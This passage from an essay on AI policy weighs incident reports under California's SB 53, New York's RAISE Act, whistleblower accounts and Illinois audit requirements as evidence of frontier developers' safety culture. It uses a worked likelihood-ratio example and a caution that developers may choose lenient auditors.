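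A scorer could count every large site that a developer uses, no matter who holds the permit. This would follow the NRC's view that a utility remains responsible for work it gives to a contractor. Developers would have to disclose their suppliers, and the score would then partly measure how carefully they choose data centres to rent. That is worth knowing, but it is even less closely related to how they test their models.

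Scoring might still work as environmental policy. If developers obtained permits and installed better controls to protect their scores, people living near the turbines would breathe cleaner air, but we could no longer learn anything about safety culture from the scores.

### More direct evidence

State laws are starting to produce evidence about model safety itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting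 in 2028.

An incident report concerns the same hazard that an outsider wants to predict, so using it as evidence doesn't require showing that a developer's habits with turbines carry over to its models. But the number of reports would be a poor measure of safety culture, because developers that look harder find more incidents. It would be more useful to know whether the developer reported an incident on time, explained its cause accurately and prevented it from happening again. Most outsiders will not be able to check this in California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and provides for the state to publish only anonymised summaries.

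SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A proven breach would be the closest equivalent in AI to lying to the FCC or the NRC. It would deserve far more weight than a missing air permit, because the public and the state depend on what developers tell them about their tests.

Employees can supply details that no routine report would contain, such as who overruled a safety team and why. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. A specific account backed by documents could justify a high likelihood ratio. Silence is harder to interpret, as it was at Upper Big Branch. Outsiders could learn more from what happened to people who complained and whether the company changed anything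 as a result.

Independent audits could provide the best evidence if auditors can read internal test results and question staff. They could check whether the safety team saw the final results before a release, or whether managers shortened a test because processors were scarce. If audits found a skipped safety test at 40 per cent of developers with weak cultures and 5 per cent of those with sound ones, such a finding would have a ratio of 8 and would raise the estimate from 30 to 77 per cent. A clean audit would lower it to 21 per cent, a larger drop than a clean permit record could justify.

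Developers could also try to influence audits. If they choose and pay their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones. Checking only whether a developer followed its own framework may make companies that promised little, such as xAI, look better. The Illinois audits will therefore be easier to compare across developers if auditors also report which tests each company ran, their results, and who had the authority to stop a release.
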